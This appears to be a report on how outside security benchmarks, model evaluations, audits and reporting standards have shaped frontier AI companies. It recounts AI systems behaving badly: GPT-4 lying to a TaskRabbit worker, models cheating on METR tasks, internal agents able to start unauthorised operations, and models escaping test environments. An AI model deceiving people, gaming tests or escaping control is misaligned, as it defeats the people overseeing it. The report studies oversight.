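Even people at the same company can disagree about what a level requires, as Anthropic's staff did over whether ASL-3 security had to stop skilled insiders. RAND's level 3 does cover insiders, so a company that met only the looser interpretation of ASL-3 might not meet RAND's level 3.

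Outsiders have very little information about how well AI companies protect their model weights. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker prefaced her own estimate by saying that this was "not publicly stated anywhere". She also said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. A company that allowed this would not meet RAND's benchmark even for level 2.

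The shared scale is still useful for comparing what companies say they should do. In February 2025 Google DeepMind recommended level 3 for a model that made AI progress about twice as fast as in 2020–2024. A year later Anthropic recommended level 4 for a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The thresholds are nearly the same, so the companies disagree about how dangerous a stolen model would be, which few readers would notice without RAND's levels.

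Citing a numbered level can also make a vague intention sound like a measurement. An outside reviewer could test some of RAND's measures. Level 3, for example, includes the protections in NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for sensitive information, as well as penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. A company that published the results of such a review would give outsiders much better evidence than one that only named a level.

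### Weights and ordinary security

If Anthropic neglected dull, general security work, as Karnofsky worries, RAND's focus on weights may have been partly to blame. But RAND had warned that an overly prescriptive framework could draw an organisation's attention away from its own needs, and it advised companies to implement one level well before investing in the next. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that sound basic infrastructure was important.

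Anthropic put a lot of effort into limiting how fast data can leave its network, which is not one of RAND's basic measures. RAND's summary of measures first lists hardware-enforced limits of this kind at level 4, and its experts argued heatedly about whether such limits worked. Anthropic therefore seems to have picked one advanced measure instead of following RAND's order. Still, RAND's focus on weights may have encouraged people to treat them as the main thing to protect.

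RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to the methods and design knowledge that make models better, which staff can give away in a short conversation. It identifies 44 ways to steal them. RAND also says most frontier developers may already be taking the measures at the lower levels. If the same is true for weights, a company that adopts RAND's level 2 may be changing very little.

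### Work on the highest levels

Others have tried to turn RAND's security level 5 (SL5) into something a company could build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first revision of a set of requirements for AI data centres. The requirements are meant to fit AI development, preserve productivity and be easy to update. The "moonshot" security research in Anthropic's Roadmap is aimed at the same attackers that level 5 is meant to stop.

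AI may make the lower levels less protective than they were in 2024. RAND associated access to many previously unknown software flaws with states, and based its scores on what attackers could do at the time. In expert tests that InfoQ reported in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found such flaws and built working attacks that exploited them. If criminals get similar tools, a system that meets RAND's 2024 benchmark for level 3 may no longer stop them.

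### How far companies have adopted the scale

RAND's scale has clearly reached the first two levels of adoption. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Magic cite it, and Google DeepMind has based its security recommendations on it since 2025. RAND was probably decisive for the numbering and much of the wording, but probably not for the underlying idea of matching security to attackers, which Anthropic had already used in 2023.

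The evidence that companies have adopted RAND's levels in their procedures is weak. Anthropic did extensive security work for ASL-3, but under its own standard, and Google DeepMind has not shown which measures it added because of RAND. No company is publicly known to have delayed a model or given up a product to reach a RAND level. Level 4 would have been the first real test, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both made reaching it conditional on what the rest of the industry does.

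## Outside testing and auditing of frontier developers

Companies that set their own capability thresholds or security levels usually also judge whether they have met them. Outside testing began in 2023 as a partial check on these judgements, and by 2026 METR had examined internal models at four companies. Other researchers want auditors to verify a company's safety practices as a whole. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but there is little evidence that research led them to agree.

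### From GPT-4 to regular reviews

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals, now METR, tested whether early versions could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. According to OpenAI's system card, these versions were ineffective at those tasks. In a widely reported example from the tests, GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. ARC Evals could not fine-tune the model (train it further) to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. It also never had the final version, which OpenAI had improved in ways relevant to the test, so its findings applied to slightly weaker models than the one released.

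By 2025 METR was also asking OpenAI for information that no test could reveal. Its evaluation of GPT-5 used an "assurance checklist" about the model. METR redacted some of the checklist's wording and some context about an interim report it had sent OpenAI on 1 August. Sato thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review the text, because METR did not intend it as a "robust formal oversight artifact".

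OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later coding model. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, at least for the risks from automated AI research and models copying themselves. One reason was the model's "time horizon", for which METR's best estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes. This means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. Another reason was that OpenAI had made no risky changes to the model's architecture or training incentives. METR could presumably learn this only from OpenAI.

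Better access would not solve every problem. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated on its tasks. eWeek (2026) reported that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* raises the problem that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

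### The gpt-oss review

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain and which OpenAI cannot take back. Before the release, OpenAI therefore imitated an attacker by training the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and to become as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It then checked whether the result reached the "high" threshold in its Preparedness Framework. METR and other outside reviewers examined the method, and in October METR (2025) published what it had recommended and how OpenAI had responded, which is a more detailed record than most claims of influence on a developer have.

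OpenAI kept the review narrow. Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk, suggest additional tests or better ways to bring out dangerous abilities, and be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. It read a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on another model, o4-mini. It then met OpenAI's researchers.

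METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent.

| METR's urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols | Fixed problems that had inflated scores and retested all models |
| Train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added artificial protocols containing deliberate errors |
| Show how biology and hacking scores change when the model has more computing power to answer | Published this for one test |
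| State the attacker's assumed computing power, expertise and data | Defined these in the published paper |
| Report how often the model refused before and after retraining, and separate refusals from inability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Give clear, justified criteria for "high" capability, and explain the use of ProtocolQA | Explained ProtocolQA's purpose but did not publish the criteria |

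METR counts the first five recommendations as implemented, which is a little generous for the third, and the last as partly addressed. OpenAI implemented only three of the other eleven. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted eight recommendations in all, but OpenAI reported nine, perhaps because it included the partly addressed one. The eight were five of the seven recommendations for bringing out the model's abilities, two of the six for additional tests, and one of the three requests for other information. OpenAI did not adopt METR's one suggested safeguard, a category OpenAI had dropped from the scope of the review. It listed the recommendations it had implemented and those it had not adopted in an appendix to the model card.

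The disagreement about criteria matters most. OpenAI first told METR that it decided through a holistic process whether a model was "high". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR could therefore help OpenAI measure the model more accurately without knowing which score would have counted as dangerous.

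The evidence that METR influenced the testing is strong. Its recommendations came before the changes, some of the changes match them closely, and OpenAI confirmed that it had adopted about half. Other reviewers also made recommendations, so METR may not deserve sole credit for each change. Comparing OpenAI's draft paper with the published one would be the best way to check. METR's post originally mentioned differences between the two, but OpenAI considered its drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the mention.

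The evidence that METR influenced the release is much weaker. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI reported that the retrained model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the "high" threshold. It said these results contributed to the decision to release. METR probably made those results more reliable. Nothing in the public record suggests that its advice put the release in doubt, and a list of changes that OpenAI could make in 14 business days was unlikely to do so.

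### The Frontier Risk Report

METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI. The review covered each company's internal use of AI rather than a particular product, so it did not depend on a release date.

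METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. No company had the right to veto it, but all four saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits after their comments. The lack of a veto was an improvement on the gpt-oss review, in which OpenAI had to approve METR's post.

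The companies kept other kinds of control. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw for any reason without METR telling the public. It could also redact or anonymise information about itself, and METR drew attention to a redaction only if it judged the redacted information highly relevant to the conclusions. METR stated that no redacted information was important to the conclusions, apart from what it noted in the report.

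METR admitted that its need for good working relationships with companies had affected the project. One result was the silent exit, and another was that METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but it creates bias if flattering claims are held to a lower standard. Avoiding comparisons also reduces the pressure on companies, because one that looks worse than its rivals has more reason to improve. The admission is credible, since METR had little to gain from it.

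METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them very hard to stop. It expected the danger to grow substantially within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

Access remained a problem when METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face breach. METR initially planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, though OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in the data. They could not question the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Some readers objected that the investigation covered only one week of the agents' activity.

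### From testing a model to auditing a company

Tests of how dangerous a model is reveal little about whether its developer stores the weights securely or follows its own policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed audits that would cover these practices too. Outside auditors with "deep, secure access" to confidential information would check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices meet the relevant standards. They would look at misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

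The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 2 auditors get more non-public information, rely less on the company's claims and assess risk across the company. Level 4 auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

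METR's Frontier Risk Report had some features of a level 2 audit, such as access to internal models and a company-wide view. But METR did not check the companies against an agreed standard, and they could withdraw if they disliked the process.

Brundage and colleagues also recommended rules to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, work on standard terms so that companies could not shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board disciplines the firms that audit American listed companies. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding held, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed.

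The co-authors include staff from METR, Apollo Research, GovAI and SaferAI, and from companies such as UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. Several of these organisations test or certify AI systems, so they could gain work if companies adopted the proposal. They also know better than most what current reviews miss.

The lead author, Miles Brundage, formerly led policy research at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) alongside the paper in January. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a nonprofit think tank that aims to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". According to The Decoder, AVERI had raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI company employees who, Brundage said, "know where the bodies are buried". METR does not accept donations from AI company employees. Such donations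 are a smaller problem for an institute that promotes audits than for one that carries them out, but AVERI also wants to help set the standards that auditors would apply to its donors' employers.

### External review at Anthropic

Less than six weeks after the auditing paper, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which included a narrow requirement for outside review of its Risk Reports. Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request such a review and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. The company listed no further changes to external review when it published version 3.3 in May.

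The April change addresses one of the paper's main concerns, since the Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, can now reject a reviewer who seems too friendly. The safeguard is still limited because Anthropic proposes the reviewers and the Trust does not have to ask for a review. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will produce meaningful oversight.

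Anthropic's rule probably did not originate with the paper. Karnofsky's push for a rewrite began long before the paper appeared, and METR had reviewed a pilot version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report in October 2025. That experience better explains version 3.0. The paper is a more plausible influence on version 3.2, because it came out three months before it and recommended safeguards against choosing lenient auditors. But Anthropic credits nobody in its change log, and a company that had just introduced external review might have seen the need for an independent check without outside advice.

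### Proposals for legislation

In June 2026 several proposals for outside assessment appeared within about two weeks. OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, a few days after a playbook for third-party evaluations. Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Anthropic wrote that "self-assessment is not enough" in its Advanced AI Framework, published a week later.

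Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* presents this as a convergence on independent verification. Fathom has spent two years promoting its own version, in which the government licenses expert organisations to check whether AI systems meet public safety standards. The draft Act uses Fathom's term for them, "Independent Verification Organizations", and this distinctive wording is better evidence of influence than anything connecting the auditing paper to a company's proposal. The two campaigns overlap, since Bri Treece of Fathom co-authored the auditing paper.

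Anthropic's framework agrees with the paper in more detail than OpenAI's does. Anthropic called for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for a lenient evaluator. But these are well-known remedies for conflicts of interest in financial auditing, so anyone who had studied that field could have suggested them.

The companies also had political reasons to publish proposals that month. A company that expects legislation has good reason to propose a version it can accept. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published its blueprint the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders.

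### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

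- internal controls that monitor the models' capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports and makes sure staff fix the problems

The Accord is voluntary and originally had no deadlines. President Trump called it morally binding. He also said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

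On 3 December the White House announced a set of deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance. The White House set no deadline for the auditors to complete their work.

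The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they must settle the standards that the auditors will presumably use. This could work well if the auditors help expose gaps in the draft standards. But a company could also agree to a narrow contract in December and then write standards to fit it in January.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with very different levels of rigour. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls and then assesses them. Although Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, the gaps she describes are real.

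### Research and the other causes

The best evidence suggests that the Accord did not originate with researchers. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation Mark Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the previous week, where he sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch at which the chief executives agreed to it. Politico's sources called him the Accord's chief architect, and two of them said that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

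The Accord broadly resembles the auditing paper, so the idea that research influenced it passes the hoop test. But a simpler explanation is that the Accord follows the way listed companies check their financial accounts, with internal controls, an internal audit team, an external auditor and an audit committee of the board. Zuckerberg and Huang both run listed companies and would have known this system well. None of the paper's more distinctive ideas, such as assurance levels, waiting periods or expiry dates for findings, appears among the Accord's four layers.

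Recent events had also given the companies reasons to act. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which their models reached outside test environments, and the Accord requires that models not access technical systems in unintended ways. Months earlier, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House had become more willing to intervene after models such as Anthropic's Mythos proved extremely good at finding security flaws.

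Audits were an old idea by then. OpenAI's 2020 report on verifiable claims had recommended a task force on third-party auditing, and nearly all the experts in GovAI's 2023 survey had supported third-party model audits. By 2026 it would have been hard to draft a safety agreement without thinking of outside auditors. Researchers probably helped make the idea familiar over several years, and METR had shown that companies could open their internal models to outsiders without obvious commercial harm. This may have made the commitment easier to sign, but it does not make the January paper a likely cause of it.

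Researchers may have more influence on what auditing comes to mean in practice, because legislators and companies will need definitions and few other people have written any. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve co-authors, 2026) examines how California is putting its frontier AI law into effect. Two of the co-authors, Michael Chen and Conrad Stosz, also worked on the auditing paper.

### Who chooses, pays and gives access

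METR's experience suggests that money is only part of the problem. METR charges the companies nothing, yet it still adjusted its process to keep them willing to take part. An evaluator cannot do its work without access to frontier models, and one reader of the Frontier Risk Report remarked that METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation.

Financial auditors, by contrast, are paid by the companies they audit, which creates a conflict of interest, but the law requires listed companies to have an audit. An American listed company that drops its auditor must disclose the change, whereas a company could have left METR's pilot without anyone outside knowing. The 2026 proposals differ in how far they would move AI companies towards such a system.

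| Proposal | Who could assess the company | Who would set the standard | What could follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Organisations licensed by a federal AI centre, CAISI | CAISI | Attorneys general could go to court |
| Anthropic's framework | Qualified evaluators, with pooled funding | CAISI | The government could block or deter deployment |
| OpenAI's blueprint | An auditor the developer retains | CAISI, but only for the method of auditing | The government could give advice |
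| White House Accord | An auditor or evaluator the company hires | The companies | The company's own board would oversee repairs |

The Accord is the only one of these that companies have agreed to follow, and it gives the auditor the weakest position. The company chooses and pays the auditor, writes the standard and, as far as anyone has announced, controls what the auditor sees. An honest company could still get a rigorous audit this way, but a less honest one could get a favourable report on a small part of its work, which customers might mistake for approval of the whole.

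Pooled funding would reduce the financial conflict, but it would not give an evaluator any right of access. The gpt-oss review suggests that an evaluator also needs some control over the scope. METR gave useful advice, but OpenAI decided which questions METR could ask and kept its criteria for danger to itself.

### How far companies have adopted outside scrutiny

Outside testing has reached the third level of adoption at OpenAI, where METR has reviewed a series of models since 2023 and the company changed its testing in response to specific advice. METR deserves much of the credit for those changes. The practice is less established at the other companies. Google and Meta took part in a pilot, and Anthropic's policy includes external review but leaves most of it to the Trust's discretion.

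None of METR's reviews is publicly known to have caused a company to delay or abandon a model, so the evidence does not reach the fourth level. This may be because METR's findings were mostly reassuring. The reviews may also have helped reduce risk by exposing weaknesses in how companies monitor their own agents, but outsiders could confirm this only if they knew what METR wrote in its private reports and what the companies fixed afterwards.

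Auditing has reached only the second level. Six companies have promised it in general terms, and in early December the deadline for hiring auditors was still weeks away. The auditing paper was at most a minor cause of that promise. Its influence will be easier to judge if the companies publish their contracts with auditors. A contract that set an assurance level, or barred hiring the firm that designed the controls as auditor, would be hard to explain by the usual practices of listed companies alone.

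## Reporting standards for evaluations: STREAM and AEF-1

Most people who want to judge a model's safety have only the model report, though an outside auditor may also see the company's confidential records. In August 2025, eight researchers proposed STREAM, a voluntary standard for what these reports should disclose about chemical and biological tests. That December, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, another voluntary standard, which sets conditions for outside evaluators' work.

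### What STREAM requires

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) built on a checklist that Luca Righetti of GovAI had written the year before. Most of the team worked at GovAI, METR, SecureBio or Stanford. They asked 23 outside experts from governments, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies for comments. Five people also used a late draft to score two recent model reports, to check whether different readers would reach similar results.

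The first version covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. It has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | Examples of what a report should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The kind of attacker the test concerns; a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions; who or what marked the answers |
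| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact model version; the safeguards active during the test |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores; the margin of error |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts scored, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Evidence that would have changed the conclusion; time allowed for interpreting results before deployment |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so at most 23 apply to any one test. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and a full point for meeting the whole criterion.

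One criterion, for instance, gives a company half a point for stating whether the result could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For a full point, the company must also give the relevant score ranges, justify them, and state whether it chose them before running the test. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, science undergraduates score 60 per cent on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scored lower would almost certainly lack expert-level skill, because the test is probably easier than helping in a real laboratory. A higher score would be only minor evidence of danger and would call for more tests.

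The information has to be in the model report itself, so a company gets no credit for details that appear only in a benchmark's original paper. The company can withhold hazardous details without losing points if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, that publicly vouches for them.

STREAM measures how well a company reports its tests, not how good the tests are. A company could run a poor test, describe it fully and get full marks. This is defensible, since outsiders can spot a bad test only if the company describes it. But a company could advertise a high score as if it were a safety rating. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

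### Three model reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, three of the same researchers, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is. For most of the tests, two of the researchers scored the reporting separately before all three settled any disagreements. They then invited the companies' safety teams to object.

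Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, including eight that were met fully. No report met the other seven, even partly. Reporting on individual tests was much patchier than the combined figure suggests.

| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | LAB-Bench subset (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
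| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons-knowledge tests (its best results) | 5 of 19 |

Many of the gaps would be easy to fill. All three companies used a version of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for it, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. Each company could have improved its report by adding what the others had included.

The criteria that nobody met include giving a sample question, fully describing how testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic, for example, used a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions", and readers couldn't tell whether these tested factual recall or planning ability. A company may worry that a sample question would help attackers or end up in training data. Reed and colleagues suggest redacting the dangerous parts,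 as OpenAI did in 2024.

Companies may already have the information needed to meet the last of those criteria, such as the biology and chemistry thresholds that OpenAI kept private during the gpt-oss review. Publishing them would take little effort, but would make an alarming result harder for OpenAI to explain away.

### How the format of a test hid an improvement

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory experiments. In its o3 report, OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio later tested the same models with its recommended version, in which the model must identify every correct answer.

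| Format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| All correct answers | 35% | 44% |

On OpenAI's version, o3 seemed no better at virology than its predecessor, but the harder version showed a gap of nine percentage points between them. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher on it. OpenAI also used an earlier, slightly different set of questions, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

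SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. OpenAI disclosed the format it used, but it didn't explain that the easier format might hide progress. STREAM would require a company to note any departure from a benchmark's usual method, which OpenAI did clearly for its modified version of ProtocolQA.

Reed and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they added human scores to Google DeepMind's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat human experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. However, the virologists had taken their test in a harder format than Gemini had. Reed and colleagues disclose this in a caption, but the difference makes the virology comparison weak evidence of whether the model was better than the experts.

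### A baseline that nobody has used

The three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM, so they show roughly what companies disclosed without it. Scoring newer reports from the same companies in the same way would show what changed. The baseline may be imperfect, because company experts commented on STREAM before publication and may have seen a draft while preparing their own reports.

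An improvement might not be due to STREAM, since Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were already becoming more detailed. A better test would focus on the criteria that no report had met and on unusual details, such as how many days staff had to interpret the results, because developers who were simply becoming more open would probably report more confidence intervals long before they reported those details. The scorer could also compare how biological and cybersecurity tests are described in the same reports. The first version of STREAM covers only chemistry and biology, so a larger improvement in the reporting of biological tests would be hard to attribute to a general trend.

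There is no publicly known case of anyone repeating the scoring, or of a developer basing a 2026 model report on STREAM. Some newer reports still contain much of what STREAM requires. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 95 per cent confidence intervals, detailed model settings, and the number of questions in most of its biological tests. It also includes human baselines for several tests. On 101 text-only virology questions, for instance, the model scored 23.8 per cent and human experts scored 22 per cent.

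But Meta's chapter on these tests does not mention STREAM, and it gives no score that would have counted as dangerous. Meta instead argues that releasing the model adds little risk because it scored no higher than similar open models. The same argument could hold for each new model even as the scores of all of them rise.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a biology test in which three AI models marked written answers by majority vote, using a rubric hidden from the tested model. It also warns that the test does not measure laboratory work, and includes a human comparison from SecureBio in which PhD-level biologists averaged less than 14 per cent.

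SecureBio helped write STREAM and supplied tests for both reports, so it may have passed on good reporting habits. But most of these details are normal scientific practice, and some appeared in reports from before STREAM. The evidence therefore doesn't clearly establish even the first level of adoption, which is citation by a developer. A fairer assessment would require scoring the leading companies' 2026 reports, ideally including OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), since that model is designed for biological research.

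### AEF-1 and the conditions for outside evaluators

While STREAM covers what a company publishes, AEF-1 ("Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations") covers whether an outside evaluator was free and able to do the work properly. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum behind AEF-1 has eight founding members, including METR, RAND, SecureBio, AVERI and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. AEF-1's first-named author, Conrad Stosz, is a former acting director of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Two SecureBio researchers, Seth Donoughe and Samira Nedungadi, worked on both STREAM and AEF-1, according to the reference list in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

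Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise the conditions. An evaluator should at least be able to ask the model its own open-ended questions, and ideally examine the model's internal workings. It needs enough computing power to explore unexpected results and enough time to be thorough. It should also decide the scope, the methods and how to present its findings.

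SecureBio has adopted AEF-1 and explains publicly how it meets each part.

| Part of AEF-1 | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | Requests versions of the model without safety filters or safety training, and discloses any access that was inadequate |
| Conflicts of interest | Sometimes takes money from companies to cover costs, but never makes it depend on the results |
| Analytic autonomy | Chooses its methods and controls its own public reports |
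| Transparency | Discloses the tests, settings, model versions and time it had |
| Sensitive information | Lets developers point out confidential business information, but not remove unfavourable findings |

SecureBio also goes beyond AEF-1. It keeps some questions entirely private and checks whether models do suspiciously better on the questions it has shared. It normally publishes its own report alongside the company's, so that the company can't quote its findings out of context.

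METR refuses all payment from AI companies, while another member of the forum has a quite different policy on payment. AEF-1 allows both policies. This makes it easier for evaluators to join, but a reader who knows only that an evaluation followed AEF-1 still has to check who paid for it.

AEF-1 has reached the third level of adoption, procedure, among evaluators. However, the best-documented adopter, SecureBio, helped write the standard and might well have worked in much the same way without it. METR's 2026 risk report, which companies could not veto, also fits the standard, but METR had its own reasons to want those terms.

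Getting developers to accept the conditions is harder, because they control access to the models. No frontier developer is publicly known to have promised AEF-1 conditions to every evaluator it works with. Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 applies to an evaluator that already has enough access for its work to be assessed. In a study of twelve African evaluation projects, they found that evaluators who designed their own tests but depended on others for computing power, funding or models were at most partly independent. They give a similar example from a 2025 joint exercise by government AI safety institutes. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record that they ran any of the models themselves.

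Regulators could give AEF-1 more force. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* says the European AI Office endorsed AEF-1's key provisions. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the office was still seeking expert advice in June 2026 on how independent and qualified external evaluators should be under the EU's Code of Practice. If the final requirements repeat AEF-1's more distinctive conditions, that would be stronger evidence of its influence than adoption by the forum's own members.

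### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI published its own advice for outside evaluators, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, on 29 May 2026. It deals mainly with AI agents, whose results depend heavily on their "harness", the software that gives a model tools, memory and chances to retry.

OpenAI recommends that evaluators first decide what they want to show. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To find out how capable a model is, they should use the strongest realistic harness, even if it suits only that model. To test safeguards, they should imitate a capable attacker with a defined budget. In one UK government test of hacking ability, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the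 score was a lower limit on what the model could do.

Evaluators should also check whether a model cheated, refused to answer, had already seen the questions or deliberately did badly, and whether the tasks themselves were faulty. For example, in METR's test of GPT-5.4, the model's estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers removed successes that it had achieved by cheating.

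OpenAI's playbook mentions neither STREAM nor AEF-1. Like STREAM, it recommends that evaluators describe the exact model, its safeguards and the methods they used to draw out its abilities. Anyone with experience of testing models could have reached the same advice, so the overlap is weak evidence of influence. The playbook is a useful supplement to STREAM because it also covers problems with agents. STREAM's criteria focus on sets of questions and hardly address those problems.

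However, it is a poor replacement for either standard. Its recommendations do not include reporting how human experts performed or which result would have changed the evaluators' conclusion. They also omit conflicts of interest and an evaluator's right to publish, which are central to AEF-1. They apply mainly to outsiders' reports, whereas STREAM would require OpenAI to disclose more about its own tests.

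In return, OpenAI advises evaluators on getting the best performance from its models, and it has let METR and Apollo Research see models' written reasoning since GPT-5. It also asks evaluators to run at least one baseline test with Codex, its own coding agent. This is sensible if customers use the model that way, and evaluators can still add other harnesses. But it gives the company being tested some influence over the method, which AEF-1 leaves to the evaluator.

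## Public scorecards and trackers of company commitments

Several groups now grade AI companies on what they have published, which, unlike testing unreleased models, doesn't require a company's permission. They do this partly in the hope that a bad grade will embarrass a company into improving. There is little evidence so far that bad grades have had this effect, and several companies have loosened their policies while being graded.

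### Three scorecards

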